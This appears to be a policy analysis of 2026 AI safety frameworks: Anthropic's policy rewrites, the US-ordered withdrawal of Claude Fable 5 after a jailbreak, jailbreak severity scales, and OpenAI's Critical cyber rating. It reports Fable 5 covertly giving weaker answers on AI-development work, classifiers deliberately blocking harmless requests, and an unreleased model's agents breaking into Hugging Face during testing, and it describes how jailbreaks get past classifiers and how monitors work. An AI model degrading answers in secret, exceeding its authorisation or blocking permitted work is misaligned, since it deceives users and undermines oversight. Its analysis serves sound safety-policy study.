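Anthropic must have an outside expert review a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits information that a researcher would need to judge the overall risk. Version 3.0 of the policy defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. A model could be very useful to someone making a biological weapon without meeting that definition. When Anthropic announced the policy, it said that none of its current models required outside review, although it was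 piloting such reviews.

Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships there. They see a nearly complete report, publish their disagreements, and judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold what it did. They receive the report up to a week after the board does, and Anthropic asks them to comment within a further 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will already have approved the report, so a critical review might arrive five weeks after their decision. The review could embarrass the company, but the reviewers cannot stop a release.

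### Delay that depends on competitors

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model are in an appendix on competitors, and they apply only to highly capable models. Anthropic will delay development and deployment in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
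- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

These promises don't require Anthropic to delay if it has no lead and even one competitor with a highly capable model can't show that it has contained the risk. When Anthropic is ahead, the promise lasts only as long as the lead. If it is six months ahead and needs a year to build adequate safeguards, the promise expires six months before they are ready.

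Version 2.2 already had a footnote that let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival ignored similar ones. But the default then was to hold the model back unless Anthropic invoked the footnote, whereas version 3.0 makes delay the exception.

The new version is stricter in one respect. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Under version 2.2, executives only had to share their deployment decisions with the board and the Trust.

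### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that governments and other companies would act when a model crossed a threshold, but the evidence was too uncertain to persuade them.

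This explains why the thresholds failed to alert the public. It is a weaker reason for dropping the release condition, because version 2.2 already had a rule for uncertain cases. Anthropic followed that rule with Claude Opus 4 and judged the resulting safeguards feasible at a reasonable cost.

Anthropic's other reasons are that governments have moved slowly and that American policy now favours competitiveness and growth. It also doubts that a single company could meet the highest safety levels alone. As an example, it cites a security standard from the research organisation RAND for stopping the most capable state hackers. RAND considers meeting that standard "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

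That example is about stealing model weights, and it doesn't carry over well to jailbreaks. A company may be unable to protect weights it already has, but it can always comply with a release condition by not releasing the model or by offering it only to people it trusts, though doing so may be ruinously expensive.

Anthropic answers that stopping could make the world less safe. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Whether the argument is right depends on how much safer the industry is with Anthropic at the front, which is very hard to measure. Every leading developer can also make the same argument about itself, and if they all act on it, none will stop.

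Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but decided this would undermine the policy's purpose. Announcing that it could no longer make the promise was more honest than keeping an empty version of it.

### Did Anthropic drop the condition because of its cost?

Critics think Anthropic gave up its promise when keeping it started to look like a disadvantage. GovAI describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards weren't ready. The newsletter Transformer covered the change under the headline "The end of voluntary pauses", and Semafor reported that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development.

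Anthropic's choices support the critics. It kept protections it had already built and could afford, and gave up requirements it doubted it could meet. In 2023 it had promised to manage its finances so that it could survive a long delay, so it must have foreseen the cost.

The timing of the rewrite is also suggestive, because it came two weeks after Anthropic decided, on February 10, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the first threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. The decision shows that Anthropic was getting close to its next set of obligations, but it is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks because the threshold concerned security and the model's own goals.

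Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

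He is right about the text, but Anthropic encouraged that impression. On the first page of version 2.2, Anthropic calls the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The warning about competitors is in a footnote twelve pages into the main text. A reader who relied on the first page had good reason to feel misled in 2026.

The critics have a weaker case if they mean that Anthropic changed the rule to release a particular model, because by its own account it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels. That is better than secretly breaking a promise. But people make such promises so that they will behave well when doing so requires sacrifice, and a company that withdraws the promise as that time approaches gives the public little of that benefit.

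### Revisions after February

In version 3.1, which took effect on April 2, Anthropic clarified two points that readers had asked about. It said it could still pause when the appendix didn't require it to, and "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but it added no obligation to pause. It also explained what it meant by doubling the rate of AI progress.

Version 3.2, from April 29, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. An outsider can therefore examine Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons even if no model counts as highly capable, but only if the trust requests it. The results may stay private.

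On May 26, shortly before it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel weapons. Under the February wording, a model met the threshold if it significantly helped an expert-backed team make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the new wording, which Anthropic says better tracks the threat, the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19, but the model must substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team can complete the whole process. A model that halved such a team's work without replacing the specialist could have met the old threshold but would not meet the new one.

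Version 3.4, from July 8, made the "highly capable" label harder to reach. Suppose AI progress would have slowed from 10 units a year to 5, but AI researchers' use of AI kept it at 10. Under version 3.1, this could have counted as doubling, because Anthropic compared progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI. Progress must now also be twice the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has seen without such help, or 20 units a year in this example. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture a dramatic acceleration rather than steady progress. A model can still qualify by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Because the label triggers mandatory outside review and the promises to delay, the change also made both less likely to apply.

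The July version requires Anthropic to disclose whenever it has redacted part of a public report. It also lets the company limit the complete report to as few as 200 employees. Previously, all regular staff could read it. Anthropic left its plan for protecting against novices with known weapons unchanged from version 3.0 to 3.4.

In November, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy ahead of its stock-market listing, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary. The Future of Life Institute criticized the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. If Anthropic activated the provisions on automated research, its promises about competitors and the requirement for outside review of any heavily redacted report would apply for the first time.

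OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would also rewrite its framework, but the April 2025 rule applies until OpenAI replaces it. Google DeepMind moved partway in Anthropic's direction when it added a tier of thresholds without safety cases and allowed itself to consider other companies' models.

### What makes a published condition binding

A condition that a company sets for itself binds it less if the company can easily change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it can change a condition without advance notice.

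Anthropic has previously loosened a rule after missing it. In 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The lapse was minor and Anthropic had good reasons for the change, but the episode shows how easily a company can relax a requirement after missing it.

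Employees provide another check, and in March 2026 Anthropic published an expanded procedure for reporting violations. But employees can report only breaches of the policy's requirements. An employee who thought the classifiers were too weak for a new model could argue under version 2.2 that Anthropic had broken the deployment standard. Under version 3.0, they would probably have to show that the classifiers were weaker than in 2025, or that a Risk Report described them inaccurately.

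California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in more than $1 million an hour, so the publicity of a lawsuit may matter more than the fine.

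Neither law sets a required level of robustness to jailbreaks. The developer chooses its safeguards, and the state can punish it for failing to follow its published framework. A developer that wants weaker safeguards can change its framework, and in California it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Enforcement may encourage vague promises, because the attorney general can more easily check a commitment to a specific number.

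Anthropic also keeps its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which addresses the state requirements. Breaking a promise in the policy therefore breaks the law only if the framework contains the same promise.

In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends going further than either law by having third parties decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

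## June 2026: the US government withdraws Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

Until June 2026, developers decided for themselves whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. That month the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after launch, because researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Fable 5 was the public successor to a model that Anthropic had held back two months earlier.

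### Claude Mythos Preview stays with selected partners

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organisations. The model was far better than its predecessors at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it did not make the model generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities.

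Anthropic's safety framework did not require this restraint. According to the newsletter Hybrid Horizons, Anthropic said so explicitly, and the framework had set no threshold for hacking ability since 2024. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes a promise that Anthropic made separately from the framework. Anthropic hoped eventually to offer models of this class to all its users, but first it had to make progress on safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It planned to refine these safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model.

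In the meantime, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers with similar models could exploit them. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits.

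Willison observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement about it, but thought the caution was justified in this case. He cited maintainers of Linux and of the widely used program curl, who had recently noticed that AI-assisted reports of security flaws had gone from mostly worthless to mostly good. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, was more worried about whether AI companies should be setting the terms of such partnerships and choosing whom to invite.

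On June 2, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organisations. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which the company and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop". One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and called its new safeguards robust enough for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model because it had become more confident in its guardrails.

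On June 2, Anthropic wanted safeguards strong and precise enough to separate attackers from defenders. The safeguards it launched on June 9 were strong but, by its own account, imprecise, so it met its condition for release by blocking a great many harmless requests. This difference makes the two statements easier to reconcile.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Both were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 ran without the cybersecurity safeguards. Public access to Mythos-level help with hacking therefore depended entirely on how well Fable 5's safeguards worked.

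When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure covers all users, most of whom never ask about security, so it is a poor guide to how often the classifiers interrupted a programmer who worked on security all day.

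In July, Anthropic published the four categories that the cybersecurity classifiers use:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Simulated attacks on a client's network; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to confirm who is asking |
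| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging; installing security updates; analysing logs | Allow, though the classifiers block some by mistake |

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless and low-risk requests as what it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin catches harmful requests that the classifiers would otherwise misjudge, and it limits what an attacker gains from a jailbreak.

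As a hypothetical example, suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 by how dangerous it looks, and a jailbreak lowers every score by 0.4. A request to write an exploit falls from 0.9 to 0.5. A classifier that blocks everything above 0.6 would let it through, but one that blocks everything above 0.2 would still stop it. The same jailbreak would lower a routine request to check some code from 0.5 to 0.1, which gets past even the stricter classifier. Someone could then truthfully report a jailbreak of the stricter system, even though it only unlocked help that a developer using the 0.6 threshold would have given without a jailbreak.

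Users complained about the margin from the start. Zvi Mowshowitz defended it in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that users could not have had an unguarded Mythos instead, because Anthropic would not have released the model without broad safeguards. Without that release, he argued, they would have been getting Opus answers 100% of the time instead of 5%.

A safeguard that was harder to defend made Fable 5 give deliberately weaker answers, without telling the user, when it detected work on developing advanced AI models. Anthropic had disclosed this only on page 13 of a 319-page system card, according to AI Central's *Grounded*. Developers were furious, and within two days Anthropic apologized and promised to make every such intervention visible.

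Before launch, an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. This shows with 95% confidence only that the discovery rate was below about one per 330 hours. Outside organisations also found no universal jailbreak for long tasks, but Anthropic disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Another partner tried harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests, a change it said had real drawbacks with business customers.

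Soon after the launch, a researcher claimed to have broken the safeguards. According to Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A separate claim, by researchers at Amazon, led to the withdrawal.

### The directive of June 12

The Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also reportedly spoke to US officials, though more about the abilities of advanced models in general than about Anthropic.

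At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export-control directive ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

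Anthropic complied with the order but called it a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the national-security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It said it had examined a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already publicly known flaws.

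The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls. These controls are poorly suited to dealing with a jailbreak, because it works equally well for American and foreign criminals. The order protected against both only because Anthropic could not tell them apart. It also covered Mythos 5, whose users were vetted defenders who did not need a jailbreak. Presumably they could return to Mythos Preview.

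### What the bypass revealed, and how Anthropic fixed it

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. Anthropic reported that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the same demonstration exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. The suspension had sent Fable 5's users to Opus 4.8, which could do everything the Amazon researchers had reported, and it did not affect Kimi K2.7, which had the same ability.

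Anthropic classed the bypass as minor, reaching only into the safety margin. That seems right for finding the flaws but less clearly right for writing the exploit, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use, which its classifiers are supposed to block. The demonstrated exploit may have been too simple to matter, since weaker models could write it too, but the safeguards still failed to block it.

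The comparison with weaker models is also limited because it covers only the flaws that the Amazon researchers happened to find, which were easy. To learn whether their method unlocked the model's full ability, someone would have to try it on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the method exposed no such ability, but it does not describe a test of this kind.

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. That second claim matters because an attacker can keep retrying. The 99% figure covers only the technique in the Amazon report. In the rapid-response experiments by Peng and colleagues, retrained classifiers were less effective against altered versions of a jailbreak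 than against the original kind.

Anthropic acknowledged that the repair, a new classifier, interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Users had already found the first version too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic had promised to narrow the margin of harmless requests it blocks, but the new classifier in effect widened it.

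The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* applied the phrase only to the new ones, but the verdict on the old ones matters more to the dispute because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had ordered the suspension. If CAISI's researchers thought the original safeguards were that strong, either the department had acted on weak evidence or it wanted even stronger safeguards for a model this capable. The public has heard the verdict through Anthropic and has not seen the tests behind it.

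On June 26, the government let a set of US organisations resume using Mythos 5, the less guarded version. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Lutnick cited significant progress in a letter that day. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the model.

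The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the government's decision to security commitments Anthropic had made, and CyberScoop describes weeks of negotiation with the White House and the Commerce Department. Because the government had obtained a stricter classifier and several promises before it lifted the controls, its decision doesn't show that it accepted Anthropic's view of the jailbreak. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce".

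### Which jailbreaks justify a withdrawal?

The case for the government rests on what officials knew on June 12. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had written that nobody had developed adequate safeguards for such a model. It then released such a model and disclosed that British government testers were making progress towards a universal jailbreak. Within three days of the release, a major technology company had a working bypass, and nobody outside Anthropic could quickly tell how broadly it worked. If it worked on harder targets, anyone with a subscription might get the abilities Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the government's concern straightforward, because such abilities in the wrong hands are a risk to national security.

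Officials may also have believed the bypass was broader than Anthropic later found. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Commerce directive* relays an Axios report that they were worried about a jailbreak that bypassed chemistry and biology safeguards as well as cybersecurity ones. If this second-hand account is right, it would explain the urgency.

A government can lift a suspension, but it can't take back an exploit that an attacker already has. Suppose officials saw a 2% chance that the bypass unlocked the model's full hacking ability, and thought attackers could then do $10 billion of damage within two weeks. The expected loss would be $200 million, which could justify a short suspension despite a 98% chance that it would turn out to be unnecessary.

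This argument weakens as test results come in. If a few days of testing cut the chance to 0.1%, the expected loss would be $10 million, and the cost of keeping the model offline would soon exceed that. The precautionary case therefore supports a suspension of several days but is much weaker for one of 18 days, unless the tests left real doubt. The Commerce Department could have answered some of this criticism by stating at the start what Anthropic had to show before the model could be restored.

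Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so applying this standard to all frontier developers would "essentially halt" new releases. The UK AI Security Institute's tests support the vulnerability claim. The institute has jailbroken every leading model it has tested, and GPT-5.5 stayed on the market despite the institute's universal jailbreak for cyberattacks.

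The government could limit the rule to models with Mythos-level abilities and suspend them only until the developer shows what a new bypass unlocks. But narrow jailbreaks are common. If researchers reported one a month and each investigation took 18 days, a model would be offline about 60% of the time. This rule would work only if investigations took hours or a few days, or if officials ignored plainly minor reports.

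Anthropic's position is weaker where it treats a narrow jailbreak as mild. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that limited jailbreaks aimed at high-risk domains are still dangerous, and adds that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. An attacker who wants to break into one company needs only one good exploit. Anthropic accepts this in its proposed severity scale, so its better argument is that this bypass gave attackers nothing new.

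On the published evidence, that argument is persuasive, and the Amazon findings alone did not justify an 18-day withdrawal. Officials may have had other evidence. The government's motives are harder to judge because the Pentagon had recently named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after disputes with the company over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The two sides were closer on whether governments should have this power. Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The company had promised since 2023 to hold back models with inadequate safeguards, but it had always expected to judge the safeguards itself. In June 2026, no law specified how serious a jailbreak had to be to require a model's withdrawal.

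### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic's answer was a common way to rate jailbreaks, which it drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist, including other AI models.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero.
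- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A published method gets the full score, and one that a trusted tester keeps secret gets zero.

The scores add up to one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is automatically CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

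Reviewers may raise the level set by the total score but may not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if the developer can't fix the jailbreak quickly, or if attackers could combine it with another one. This rule prevents a developer under commercial pressure from arguing a bad score down. It also lets reviewers rate a narrow jailbreak as severe, which answers part of AI Frontiers' objection.

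However, the floor can change over time, because capability gain depends on what else attackers can use. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that would have been scored as a serious gain in December 2021 is CJS-0 today.

That makes sense for a flaw that defenders have learned to detect, but it is more troubling when the baseline moves because another developer has been careless. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. If one did, a jailbreak that unlocked all of Fable 5's hacking abilities could score zero. Anthropic's 2023 policy had avoided this problem by excluding other companies' dangerous models from the baseline.

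Based on Anthropic's findings, the Amazon bypass would have scored CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything it revealed. But the score depends on a comparison that somebody has to run and officials have to trust. By the evening of June 12, Anthropic had made a first comparison and said that GPT-5.5 and other models could do the same. The government lacked an independent check, which a scale does not provide. Anthropic's draft also sets no level at which a developer should withdraw a model, so two parties could agree that a jailbreak was CJS-3 and still disagree about what to do.

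The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, later published its own version. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes it as strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though the publication could not confirm that Anthropic was involved.

| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
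| What the attacker gains | Capability gain and breadth | Capability gain and scope, each from 0 to 3 |
| How likely an attack is | Ease of weaponization and discoverability | Ease of deployment and ease of discovery, each from 0 to 3 |
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |
| Role of capability gain | A score of zero ends the assessment | Sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores |
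| Baseline | Tools available on the day of assessment | Also moves as other tools improve |

The Forum's top score for capability gain means that the jailbroken model is about as useful for cyberattacks as one without safeguards. A score of zero means that developers should handle the jailbreak through their ordinary policies, though it may still be harmful. In December 2026 the framework was still a draft, open for comment until December 21, and the Forum advised against relying on it in the meantime.

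### What became of the commitments

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic committed to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, tell it quickly about significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. The Forum's draft is the most visible progress towards that standard. The other three commitments are hard for outsiders to check because they mostly concern what Anthropic shows officials in private.

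Anthropic also opened a program on HackerOne for people who find cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, describes this as a big change in how seriously companies take jailbreaks and notes that OpenAI's bug bounty for ChatGPT still excluded them. In July, FAR.AI searched for a universal jailbreak and did not find one. This gave some independent support to Anthropic's claims for the safeguards, but only for attacks that did not adapt to the model's responses.

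The government now has a more formal role in deciding who gets the unguarded model. On October 6, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its existing program for vetted security teams and divided the result into three tiers. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic and the US government jointly vet members of the top tier. These organisations may test power grids, flight systems and payment networks. Ji's worry that companies set the terms alone now applies less to that tier, although Anthropic still designs the program and vets the other two.

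Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 under the different settings, with five attempts at each of ten simulated cyber operations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results:

| Access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense tier, for investigating incidents and analysing flaws | 46 of 50 | 4 |
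| Red Team tier, for authorized simulated attacks | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The same model goes from completing no operations to completing 68% of them when Anthropic changes its safeguards. Vetting is therefore as important as jailbreak resistance, because an attacker who gets into the Red Team tier under a false identity needs no jailbreak for these tasks. That risk helps explain why the tier is open only to organisations and why reviews may take weeks.

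Monitoring has become less uniform since the launch. In June, Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for all use of Mythos-class models and presented it as an important part of its defences. By October, it had approved some organisations to use Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 without retention. It also let them join the new program without retention until it could offer a system that keeps the data in their own cloud accounts. These customers may be trustworthy, but Anthropic would find it harder to notice if one of their accounts were stolen.

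Anthropic has continued the Fable line. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists Fable 5.2 among the models that the security company Gray Swan tested for a tracker launched in December. Anthropic has also relaxed the restriction at issue in June. According to the system card for Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic still aims to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as before but now allows the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Apart from the one exploit, that is what the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to make Fable 5 do.

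## OpenAI's cyber thresholds and restricted access in 2026

OpenAI's safety framework had a threshold for hacking ability, while Anthropic's had none when that company reserved Mythos Preview for vetted defenders. In 2026, OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months. OpenAI still released them, with strict safeguards for the public and looser ones for customers it had vetted.

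### From High to Critical

On February 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. This was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, so the model's release depended on safeguards. A month later, OpenAI extended High cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

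On August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out for Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By September 1 it had run more tests and designated Astra Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra.

The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra broke out of a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their copy lacked some of the official version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to get past them. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

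An outside test by the security company Irregular produced less striking results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* notes that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described successes against two. OpenAI could therefore have argued that Astra was only High, but it chose the higher rating, which carried more requirements.

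### Safeguards before release

For a Critical model, OpenAI requires adequate safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model. That summer, during a test of hacking ability, agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented this, so a model used internally without safeguards may be more dangerous than one released with them.

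According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some frontier training for two weeks after the incident, including some of Astra's, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It delayed certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, restarting the main one on August 28. It encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored every internal use in which the model could operate tools. Staff could not use a new version widely as a coding agent until it had passed alignment tests.

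These were real delays, but OpenAI had promised in 2025 to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It paused parts of the work while the rating was provisional, and when it announced the final rating, it also declared the safeguards good enough for release. No model was therefore officially rated Critical while still waiting for safeguards. A precautionary rule ought to work this way, but as a result outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have stopped all the work if the safeguards had taken a year.

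### What the public version blocks

The safeguards have to cover both malicious users and models that take harmful actions nobody authorized. OpenAI considers malicious users' whole campaigns as well as single answers, because an attacker can spread harmless-looking steps across several conversations and accounts. The worst cases it considers include an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, an attack on industrial control systems, and a break-in at an international financial institution that costs billions of dollars.

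The public version of Astra has several layers of protection:

- OpenAI trained the model to refuse forbidden requests, using jailbreaks written by automated attackers.
- In higher-risk uses, a classifier reads the model's activations. If it detects signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the reply while a second check decides whether to block it.
- The kind of two-stage monitoring used on ChatGPT agent checks every conversation, now for cyber as well as biological content.
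- Accounts that look risky get a version that refuses most dual-use security requests, and monitors that consider more of the account's activity.
- Another monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions. It can pause or end a task.

The last monitor runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before it intervenes, and it also interrupts legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may stop long tasks unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through the API stops without that option.

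### How well the safeguards resisted attack

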